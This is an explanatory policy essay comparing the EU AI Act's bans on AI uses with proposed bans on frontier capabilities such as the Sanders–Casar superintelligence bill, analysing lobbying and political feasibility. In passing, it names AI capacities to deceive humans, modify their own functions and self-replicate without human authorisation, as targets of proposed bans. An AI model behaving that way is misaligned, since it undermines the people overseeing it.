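# How bans on AI uses differ politically from bans on frontier AI capabilities

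## What are the two kinds of ban, and how could one help the other?

Legal bans on artificial intelligence (AI) take two main forms. A use ban forbids using AI for a stated purpose, whatever the system. For example, a town hall that scores residents on their conduct can break one with quite simple software. A frontier capability ban forbids developing or releasing the most advanced AI systems if they have a stated ability or pass a stated level. It applies to frontier developers, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that train the most capable general-purpose models. The most ambitious version would ban superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability at most or all intellectual tasks.

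The European Union has banned some uses of AI since 2025, but bans on frontier capabilities exist only as bills and campaign demands. Some campaigners treat the European bans as a precedent, and reason that governments that have outlawed some AI will find it easier to outlaw more. The worry is that banning a shop from using cameras to read its staff's emotions may have little to do, politically, with banning one of the world's richest companies from building its next product.

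### The use bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024. Its Article 5 began with eight prohibited practices, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists. In plain words they are:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that harm them;
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability;
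- social scoring, which means rating people on their conduct or character and treating them worse for it;
- predicting from a profile alone that a particular person will commit a crime;
- scraping facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases;
- inferring emotions at work or in education;
- sorting people by their biometric data into sensitive categories such as race or religion;
- identifying people in public places by their faces or other biometric data in real time for law enforcement, with some exceptions.

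These prohibitions applied from 2 February 2025, and authorities could enforce them from 2 August that year. The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A year after the start date, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any enforcement. Article 5 is therefore good evidence that a large legislature will pass AI bans, though so far it offers little evidence about what happens when such bans harm someone's interests.

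The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since extended the list to prohibit AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. Legislators added them even though they wrote the regulation mainly to lighten the AI Act. It postpones the duties on high-risk systems and cuts paperwork for smaller firms, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

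Article 5 prohibits practices but leaves the technology itself lawful. The AI Act does not cover research, testing or development before a system reaches the market, and its national security exemption excludes military, defence and national security uses. The 2026 regulation makes the distinction between practices and technology more explicit. Its twelfth recital (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles) says that the prohibition on abusive images should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate or manipulate images.

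Under the European Commission's guidelines, Article 5 also applies to general-purpose systems, so it places some limits on frontier developers. Providers are expected not to sell systems that are "reasonably likely" to behave or be used in a prohibited way. Under the new image rules, a provider may not market a system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates the forbidden material unless it has reasonable safeguards in place. The regulation's suggested safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its outputs. A company can do all of that and still make its models more powerful, which a frontier capability ban would prevent.

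### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most developed ban on frontier capabilities is an American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently prohibit building or deploying superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill's text defines superintelligence as any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

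The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, first proposed a lower threshold. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The difference matters because developers would presumably build a system that matches people before one that exceeds them.

The bill also covers systems well short of superintelligence. It forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) counts six of these, the first being the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to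 deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Del Schlangen, who wrote the article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that this clause would outlaw systems already in use, because the sponsors themselves have said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. That is a fair reading of the wording Schlangen quotes. The ban could therefore restrict developers immediately, and not only when somebody comes close to superintelligence.

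A separate provision would immediately pause work on advanced AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as AI trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. The pause would end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department, and would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence that was built. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, using export controls among other means.

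Individuals who broke the prohibitions could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which usually means forced dissolution. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* compares these penalties with the existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Both are much harsher than a fine of 7 per cent of turnover, which looks more like ordinary business regulation.

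The bill, S. 5493, has been introduced in the Senate. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Casar has suggested a narrower "skinny bill" for the next Congress against recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on 8 September that a parallel bill in the United Kingdom also seeks to ban superintelligent AI. Neither the American nor the British bill has become law.

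### The precedent argument

The fullest public case for building on existing bans comes from the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, with more than 300 prominent signatories. The organisers define a red line as an internationally agreed prohibition on an AI use or behaviour too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. They write on the campaign's website that red lines "already exist and are gaining momentum".

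The campaign cites several precedents. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation opposes social scoring and mass surveillance, the Council of Europe has a treaty on AI and human rights, and the EU AI Act prohibits some uses of AI. In 2024, the American and Chinese heads of state agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. The same year, leading scientists issued a statement in Beijing asking for limits on systems that replicate or evolve without human oversight, and AI companies pledged at the Seoul summit to set thresholds for intolerable risk. The campaign aims to "build upon the principles and precedents set by these powerful efforts" until states have a binding agreement.

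The strongest version of the argument is that a ban on superintelligence would add to a list governments have already started, which ought to be easier than persuading them to start one. Before Article 5, a legislator who proposed banning any kind of AI had to defend the idea that a government may prohibit some AI at all. The EU has now established that principle in law, backed it with heavy fines, and extended it during a round of deregulation. Officials have definitions and guidelines to work from, and authorities to enforce them. Rival powers have also agreed on at least one limit, on nuclear command. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay by supporters of the campaign on the OECD's AI policy site, takes much the same view, arguing that the world can build on existing efforts even though they are fragmented and often voluntary.

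The organisers' own examples show where the argument will be hard to defend. Those with legal force, the AI Act's prohibitions and the Council of Europe's treaty, cover uses of AI and human rights, while those that address AI capabilities are company pledges and statements by scientists and civil society. None is a case of a government forbidding a frontier developer to build something.

Supporters of red lines distinguish uses from behaviours. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, Stuart Russell and other members of a council on the future of AI explain that governments would typically enforce limits on use by punishing violations afterwards, whereas limits on behaviour may call for design requirements before release. For example, a use ban would forbid a police force to run AI surveillance on street cameras, while a behavioural red line would require the developer to build a system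 that refuses to do so, whoever asks. A frontier capability ban can go further than both, because it would outlaw a system that has the forbidden ability even if the system reliably refrained from using it.

One of the campaign's example red lines comes close to a ban on superintelligence. It would prohibit developing systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. This is effectively a frontier capability ban, and it closely resembles Casar's skinny bill. However, the campaign does not endorse any particular red line, and its text does not call for a ban on superintelligence. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, they cited as precedents the criminal law on nuclear weapons and the companies' own promises to stop development if safeguards fell behind, but they did not mention Article 5.

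### Easier for whom, and when?

"Easier to achieve" is a claim about political feasibility, meaning how likely given actors are to get a measure adopted and kept if they try at a given time. In *Political Feasibility* (2012), Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith treat feasibility as depending on who acts, what they do, what outcome they seek and the context. Hard constraints, such as the laws of nature, make an outcome impossible. Soft constraints, such as economic interests, institutions and culture, only lower the chance that an attempt succeeds, and people can change them over time.

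So nobody can call a superintelligence ban feasible or infeasible without saying for whom, when and what it would require. Casar's full bill would create a cabinet department and pause a whole branch of an industry. His skinny bill would do one thing, and he thinks it might attract some Republicans in the new Congress. Both have the same sponsor, but the skinny bill would come later and require less, so its chances differ. A bill with no chance of passing can also be an attempt to make a later one easier to pass. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) took the announcement as a sign that Sanders sees an audience for much more aggressive policy, even if this effort fails.

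The precedent argument therefore claims that Article 5 and similar bans make a ban on frontier capabilities more likely to succeed. They could do so in two ways, which people tend to confuse. An enacted ban can be evidence of how legislators, companies and voters were already inclined to behave before the vote. It can also be a cause, if it changes the law, institutions, coalitions or expectations in ways that help the next ban pass. A ban can help in one of these ways without the other. Article 5 might be almost no evidence of how the US Congress would treat OpenAI, yet still leave behind trained inspectors and tested legal definitions that a later ban could use. A ban's effects can also make the next ban harder to pass. If other legislators copy the EU's recital on image generation along with its bans, they will adopt a rule that capability development should stay free.

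### When a difference defeats the argument

Article 5 and the Sanders–Casar bill differ in many ways, but listing the differences is not enough to refute an analogy between them. The philosophy of analogy helps identify which differences matter. In *Models and Analogies in Science*, Mary Hesse (1966) distinguished the similarities between the two things compared from the relation, within each, between its features and the result of interest. For an argument to a new case, Hesse required that second relation to be causal. The analogy fails if the new case lacks the features that caused the result in the first. Paul Bartha (2010) built a fuller theory on a similar idea in *By Parallel Reasoning*. Whoever argues by analogy must first say what connected the features to the result in the known case, and a difference damages the argument when it gives reason to doubt that the same connection could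 hold in the new one.

Suppose a landlord lets one tenant keep a cat, and a neighbour then asks to keep a dog. Dogs bark, but whether that ruins the neighbour's case depends on why the landlord allowed the cat. If it was because cats are quiet, that reason doesn't apply to a barking dog. If it was because the landlord couldn't afford an empty flat, barking matters far less, and the more relevant question is whether flats are still hard to let. The dog's colour is also a difference, but no plausible reason for allowing the cat would make it relevant. The landlord may also have added a clause on pets to every lease after the cat moved in, which gives the neighbour a procedure to use whether or not the dog barks. Barking can therefore make the first permission poor evidence of what the landlord will accept, while leaving some of that permission's effects in place.

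By this test, some contrasts between the two laws are irrelevant. For example, one is European and the other American. That affects their chances, but it is a difference between places, not between kinds of ban. American states such as Texas and California have been writing AI prohibitions too.

Three other differences could weaken the link between an enacted use ban and a later frontier capability ban. The first is who the ban burdens. Use bans affect many deployers, the organisations that use AI in their own work, such as employers, shops and police forces, while a frontier capability ban would affect a handful of powerful developers. If use bans passed because nobody had enough at stake to fight them hard, they are little guide to how a fight with those developers would go. The second is how much money and military power governments would forgo. A state that gives up social scoring may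 still refuse to give up a technology that President Trump, speaking in the week of the bill's introduction, described as a race that decides who wins. The third is the state of the evidence. European legislators banned "nudification" apps after the apps had spread and hurt people, whereas the case against superintelligence rests on early warning signs and on forecasts that experts dispute.

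## Who would lose from each ban, and how well can they resist it?

A ban on using cameras to read staff's moods takes a minor management tool away from employers, while a ban on building the next frontier model stops a developer from pursuing its main purpose. How hard the losers fight depends on the size of the loss and how many of them share it.

### Why small groups fight harder

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation of who fights a law in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a campaign defeats a law, every firm the law would have hurt benefits, including those that paid nothing, so each firm would rather let the others pay. In a large group, one member's contribution hardly affects the result, so most members hold back and the campaign may never start. In a small group, a single member may gain enough to justify paying for the whole campaign. Olson called such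 a group "privileged". If the campaign costs C and is worth V to the group as a whole, a member will pay for it alone when its share of the gain is greater than C/V.

Suppose two bans would each cost their losers 200 million dollars, but one falls on 10,000 deployers, who lose 20,000 dollars each, and the other on five developers, who lose 40 million each. In both cases, a 5 million dollar lobbying campaign would cut the ban's chance of passing by 20 percentage points. That reduction is worth 40 million dollars to either group as a whole, so C/V is one eighth. Each developer would gain 8 million dollars from the campaign and would pay for all of it if it had to. No deployer would do the same, because each would gain only 4,000 dollars.

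The deployers could easily afford the campaign together. Split equally, it would cost each of them 500 dollars for an expected saving of 4,000. But if every dollar buys the same amount of influence, one deployer's 500 dollars lowers the ban's chance by 0.002 percentage points, which is worth 40 cents to that deployer. A developer that pays an equal share, 1 million dollars, lowers the chance by four percentage points, which is worth 1.6 million dollars to it. With these figures, losers would be willing to pay alone if there were at most seven of them and they all lost the same amount. If the campaign cut the ban's chance by only ten points, no developer would pay for all of it, but two could split the cost and both gain.

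Large groups do sometimes organise. Olson argued that they attract members with members-only benefits, such as insurance, training or professional advice, and use the subscriptions to pay for lobbying. A chamber of commerce or a police union can fight a ban because it already exists for other reasons.

George Stigler went further in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), concluding that industries generally acquire the regulation they live under and that officials design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. Politicians need votes and money, and a compact industry can supply both in return for subsidies or barriers against competitors. Dickinson applies Olson and Stigler to technology law in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) and expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them. On this view, a developer might welcome licensing because it keeps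 newcomers out, but it has no obvious reason to want a ban on its own next product.

An industry's political strength also changes over time. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes a race between policymakers, who need time to learn what harm a technology does, and companies, which use that time to grow into a powerful interest group. He lists four sources of a group's power: the number of votes it can deliver, how sympathetic the public is to it, its money, and where its voters live. Frontier developers are rich, but they employ few people relative to their wealth and the public does not much like their product. In a March 2026 NBC News poll cited by Fortune (2026), 57 per cent of American voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

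Callander's race is a problem for anyone who hopes to start with use bans and work up to a ban on frontier capabilities, because developers keep growing during the years spent on the easier bans. Even if each use ban makes a frontier capability ban slightly more acceptable, the delay could hurt that ban's chances more than the precedent helps them.

### Placing the bans in Wilson's scheme

Olson's account deals mainly with the people who lose from a policy, and the political scientist James Q. Wilson added those who gain. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he sorted policies by whether the losses and the gains each fall on a small group or are spread across many people, which gives four kinds of politics.

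| | Diffuse benefits | Concentrated benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Diffuse costs** | Majoritarian politics, such as a ban on social scoring by any organisation | Client politics, such as a subsidy for one industry |
| **Concentrated costs** | Entrepreneurial politics, such as a ban on superintelligence | Interest-group politics, such as a dispute between an industry and a trade union |

A ban on superintelligence fits entrepreneurial politics well. Everybody would benefit if the warnings are right, while a handful of companies and their investors would bear the cost. Wilson chose this name because somebody has to act as an entrepreneur for a public that will not organise itself. His examples included American laws on car safety and clean air, which passed after campaigners such as Ralph Nader turned public anger against well-organised industries. Concentrated opposition makes a law harder to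 pass but, as these examples show, not impossible.

Bans on AI uses affect different groups. The ban on inferring emotions at work comes close to majoritarian politics, because it burdens many employers slightly and protects many workers. The ban on indiscriminately scraping facial images affects very few companies, which sell recognition databases. Live facial recognition matters most to police forces, which are organised and politically respected. The contrast between many weak deployers and a few strong developers fits some of Article 5, but not the parts that negotiators argued about most.

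### Who fought which part of the AI Act

The AI Act allows a fairly direct comparison because the same institutions negotiated both its bans on certain uses and its duties on powerful models in the same months of 2023.

Governments led the resistance to Article 5, on behalf of their police and border authorities. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) draws on more than 100 documents from closed meetings of member states' ambassadors. In November 2022 the French representative insisted that the law keep its exclusion for security and defence "at all costs". France wanted the exclusion to cover not only the armed forces but any authority acting on national security grounds. Eight other governments later supported the French position. A source in the European Parliament called the battle one of the toughest of the negotiation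 and said the Parliament lost it.

Governments also fought over individual prohibitions. The final text lets police use live facial recognition when investigating 16 listed crimes, and France and six other countries had pushed for a longer list. Greece wanted the ban to exempt prisons and border zones. Spain, which already used software to predict crime, defended it as an important police tool, and Ireland, Finland and the Czech Republic argued against banning it completely. The prohibition on inferring emotions covers workplaces and schools but lets police and immigration authorities do it. According to Statewatch, a civil liberties group, a little-known body of police officials called the European Clearing Board worked extensively to weaken the Act's safeguards, and police forces have claimed credit for many of the exemptions.

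There is much less evidence of private deployers opposing the bans. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) reports that Uber complained that the draft treated every AI system used in employment as high-risk, and that Snap objected to the same label for biometric categorisation. Those complaints concerned the Act's paperwork for permitted systems. Neither company appears to have campaigned seriously against a prohibition, which is roughly what Olson would predict.

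Interior ministries are few and organised, and their governments were already taking part in the negotiation. They could obtain exemptions from Article 5, so they did not need to defeat it. The prohibitions that survived intact mostly had scattered losers. This weakens Article 5 as evidence for the precedent argument. It also suggests that exemptions would be harder to use in a frontier capability ban. Negotiators could satisfy the police and still have a ban that bound employers and schools, but exempting the frontier developers from a capability ban would leave hardly anybody for it to bind.

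#### The fight over general-purpose models

The rules on general-purpose models had different opponents. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the European Parliament proposed new duties for developers of foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted by other companies to many tasks. Developers would have had to show that they had dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Developers of generative models would also have had to summarise the copyrighted material in their training data. The proposal fell well short of banning any model.

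American companies lobbied heavily in response. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 277 meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament registered in 2023 up to mid-October. Of these, 185 were with companies and trade associations. Senior Commission officials held 97 such meetings that year, 84 of them with industry. Google and Microsoft were among the most frequent visitors. Meta sent member states a 134-page document proposing its own wording for dozens of articles. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply, then withdrew the threat.

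The companies mainly argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying models. Microsoft asked the Commission in March 2023 for rules on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes of the meeting. OpenAI had made a similar argument in a paper it sent to officials in September 2022, which said that its language model GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself (quoted in eDiscovery Today, *OpenAI Lobbied*, 2023). Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) pointed out that OpenAI was publicly calling for stronger safeguards at the time.

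By the autumn, European start-ups had taken over much of the lobbying. Mistral AI, a French developer founded in April 2023, had 22 employees and a former French digital minister, Cédric O, as its main lobbyist. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) found that Aleph Alpha, a German developer, had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November. In its lobbying papers, Aleph Alpha also asked for rules on applications only. On 10 November the talks stalled when Germany, France and Italy refused to accept tighter rules for foundation models, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), an academic site on constitutional law. The Parliament and the Spanish presidency had wanted outside audits of the most powerful models and pre-release tests of how easily people could misuse them.

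The three governments then set out their position in a joint paper, described in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). They proposed codes of conduct with no sanctions at first, and stated that the Act was meant to regulate how people apply AI, "not the technology as such". The December compromise kept transparency duties for general-purpose models and reserved the heavier obligations for models above a computing-power threshold. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that only OpenAI's GPT-4 passed the threshold at that point. Mistral's director, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act perfectly manageable for his company.

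Corporate Europe Observatory believes that lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha decided the outcome. This is plausible, but the meeting counts and lobbying papers are better evidence of access than of influence, and France and Germany had their own reasons for wanting a European competitor to the American companies. Mistral's case also suggests that a developer can resist regulation without a large lobbying budget. With 22 employees, it could not outspend larger companies in Brussels, but it had a government that wanted it to succeed.

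A duty to test models and disclose information was enough to put the whole Act at risk, so a ban on capabilities would presumably meet more resistance. The companies' argument is at least as much of a problem for the precedent argument, because companies that say "regulate applications, not technology" are presenting rules on use as the alternative to rules on capabilities. A developer can accept Article 5 without conceding anything about what it may build, and can point to Article 5 as proof that regulating use works.

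France's later behaviour shows how much a government's view of a ban can depend on who would lose from it. France, which had fought for police exemptions and against model rules, joined Spain in 2026 in asking for a ban on AI that generates sexual deepfakes. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI*, the two countries got the ban into the member states' negotiating position with German and Slovak support. No national champion made such tools, and no ministry spoke for their makers.

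### The same companies on two American laws

American companies have made a similar distinction at home. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act resembles a use ban, although it punishes publishing an image rather than making it. Meta and Google supported it, and it passed the House by 409 votes to 2. Digital rights groups were the main opponents, because they feared that platforms would delete lawful material to avoid penalties.

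Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable damage. That last provision was a mild, conditional ban on frontier capabilities. Anthropic asked for changes and, after winning several, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. Microsoft had made a similar argument to the Commission.

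The comparison can't isolate the effect of who loses, because the two laws also differ in other ways. Take It Down was federal, while SB 1047 would have applied in a single state. Victims of fake intimate images were already testifying to legislators, while SB 1047 dealt with disasters that had not happened. Still, the companies' change of side is what the theory predicts. Take It Down gave large platforms a compliance task they could manage and left their models untouched, whereas SB 1047 would have given the state a say in whether they could release their most expensive product.

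### What AI money did in the 2026 midterms

By 2026 the industry had built the kind of organisation that Olson's theory predicts. Its main instrument was the super PAC, an American political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a single federal rulebook that overrides state laws. By April it and its affiliates had raised more than 140 million dollars, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The money came from very few donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm, gave 25 million dollars each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another 25 million.

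Much of the rest of the industry's money went to supporters of stronger regulation. Anthropic gave 40 million dollars to Public First Action, a group whose super PACs back candidates who want stronger safeguards. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts total spending by AI-focused super PACs at 72.3 million dollars. Groups that favour light regulation spent 27.9 million of this, and groups that want more regulation, including some funded by teachers' unions, spent 44.4 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker's total of 79 million dollars across 68 congressional seats.

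The industry's network did badly in competitive races. It spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, whom her Democratic opponent called "Data Center Darline", and she lost. Gage counts two more competitive general-election races that the network entered, both for the House, and it lost those too. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only South Carolina as competitive. Leading the Future did win in safe seats, but those wins are weak evidence of its influence. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, illustrates this with Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry, whose candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

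The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent more than 8.1 million dollars against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's law on frontier AI safety, and Public First spent about 15 million to support him. Bores lost, but this was at most a limited success for the industry, because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety and had been the favourite, backed by a 10 million dollar contribution from Michael Bloomberg.

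Hashim, who writes for the newsletter Transformer, concludes that members of Congress will now fear the industry's money less and that strong legislation has become much more likely. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a seat in the House with support from Public First's network. But Democrats won almost everywhere that night, so it is hard to separate the effect of AI spending from the general swing. Gage makes that point about groups that attacked eleven pro-industry candidates, all of whom lost. Hashim also thinks AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures.

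The results only partly support Olson's theory. It explains who organises, and as it predicts, a few very rich losers from regulation paid for a national campaign almost by themselves, but the campaign achieved little. One reason may be that a frontier developer helped fund the opposing campaign, whereas Olson's simple picture assumes that an industry has one shared interest.

Neither network was fighting over a ban, so the results were not a defeat for a ban's opponents. A news article republished by Rep. Lieu's office found that both networks accept some safeguards and that they disagree most about whether federal rules should override state laws. When Hashim predicts strong legislation, he means safety standards, compulsory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. Anthropic could tolerate rules of that kind and might even benefit from them. But a ban on building the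 next generation of models would hurt both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the division that helped regulation in 2026 might then disappear.

### How a concentrated industry could make a ban easier

Facing few opponents has some advantages for a government. Ten companies are much easier to inspect than 10,000. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy institute, estimated that about ten developers would fall into the EU's top tier of models, whereas Article 5 applies to any employer or school that might quietly install prohibited software. A small group of companies can also negotiate together and accept a deal, each knowing that its competitors have accepted it too. These advantages favour a frontier capability ban, since political feasibility includes keeping a law as well as passing it. They may not last, though, because more companies can reach any fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper. GPT-4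 was once the only model above the EU's threshold, but many have passed it since.

Companies can also gain from limits on each other. The economist Bruce Yandle called this pattern "Bootleggers and Baptists" in a 1983 article. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers liked the same laws because they removed legal competition for a day. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that AI safety follows the same pattern, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and leading developers as the bootleggers. It worries that large companies will back rules that small ones cannot afford to follow.

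The EU compromise of 2023 fits Yandle's pattern, except that the rule favored the smaller company. Mistral ended up comfortable with a threshold that put the heavier duties on its largest American competitor. A capability ceiling could appeal to other companies in the same way. A company two years behind the leaders would have time to catch up if the leaders had to stop, and a company whose models sit just below the ceiling could keep selling them without worrying that a rival would release a better one. Callander thinks policymakers should try to split the industry, because divided companies cannot overwhelm the political system together and would have reason to reveal, as they lobby, what they privately know about the technology.

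Yandle's theory explains why a company would support a rule that hurts its rivals more than itself. The bootleggers in the theory wanted to go on selling alcohol, but a ban on superintelligence would force most frontier developers to give up their central plan. Most of those now behind are spending heavily in the hope of taking the lead. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect companies to support licensing, thresholds and temporary pauses than a permanent prohibition.

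Other potential bootleggers work outside the industry. Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, written while SB 1047 was pending, warns that doctors, lawyers and teachers would press any regulator of AI models to protect their jobs. The newsletter presents this as a reason not to create such a regulator, but it also makes these professions potential allies for anyone who wants a ban. Professions that expect AI to replace them have a concentrated interest in stopping it, and they already have unions and associations. Their support would move a frontier capability ban from Wilson's entrepreneurial politics towards interest-group politics, in which both sides have money and members. The teachers' unions that helped fund super PACs in 2026 are an early sign of this, though they were opposing the industry's candidates, not asking for a ban on superintelligence.

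Business power also depends on how closely the public is watching. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied corporate takeover rules in several countries and found that managers usually got what they wanted when the subject was technical and voters ignored it. Politicians relied on the managers' expertise, and nobody punished them for it. Once an issue became prominent, politicians had to think about voters, and the managers' advantages counted for less.

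American politics in 2026 gives this some support. Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, despite the industry's wealth. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But the question combined AI with data centres, and nearby data centres raise worries about electricity bills and noise that are unrelated to superintelligence. In June, an industry lobbyist had told Fortune that he was not convinced AI was a top priority for voters.

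The European record is less encouraging for campaigners. AI was prominent in public debate in 2023, but developers still won most of what they wanted on foundation models, because negotiators settled the details in closed meetings and the public didn't know what was in the draft. A simple ban may have an advantage over a complicated regulation, because voters can follow an argument about whether to allow superintelligence more easily than one about model evaluations. But they would find it harder to follow the definitions that decide which systems the ban covers, and developers could concentrate their efforts on those definitions.

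### What developers say they support

Leading developers no longer oppose all regulation of frontier AI. OpenAI lobbied against the EU's early plans for general-purpose models, but it was later the first American developer to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for them, according to OpenAI (2026). The code is milder than it might have been, and Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports that two campaign groups accused large technology companies of lobbying to weaken it.

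In September 2026 Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, addressed the UN Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Aguirre (2026) responded in *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants much stricter controls. He called for licensing before development, criminal liability for executives and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, particularly recursive self-improvement. The executives' requests would produce more information about what companies are building, whereas the halt would stop companies from building some of it.

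The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, also leaves the companies in control of development. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and the accord does not forbid superintelligence.

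A broader group signed the Paris declaration of 9 November, including six governments, among them France, Canada and the Netherlands, and companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits them to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. It also commits them to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent third-party evaluation. This is a considerable change for France and Mistral, which both resisted binding rules on models in 2023. The commitments concern how developers test and manage powerful systems, on the assumption that developers will keep building such systems.

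Anthropic has come closest to accepting a limit on development itself. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment work. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. Anthropic is giving up time to its competitors, which few people would have predicted from the lobbying of 2023. But it chose the length of the training delay, can end it at any time, and is continuing smaller-scale research. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

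## How much money is at stake in each ban?

Anthropic could afford to delay a training run for six weeks. The cost of a legal ban is harder to establish. The European Commission never published a cost estimate for the bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act, and the AI investment totals reported in the news don't measure what anyone would lose by stopping.

### What the use bans cost

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put the total compliance costs of the proposed AI Act at 100 to 500 million euros by 2025, all of it for high-risk systems, which companies may sell if they document and test them properly. The summary gave no figure for the Act's prohibitions.

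According to the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), the Commission's internal reviewers rejected a first draft of the assessment, partly because it did not justify the choice of the four practices to be banned. They approved the second draft but still asked where its cost figures came from. The cost table attached to their opinion includes 6,000 to 7,000 euros per application for compliance, plus the cost of audits and of staff for the new authorities, but no cost for companies that must withdraw a product.

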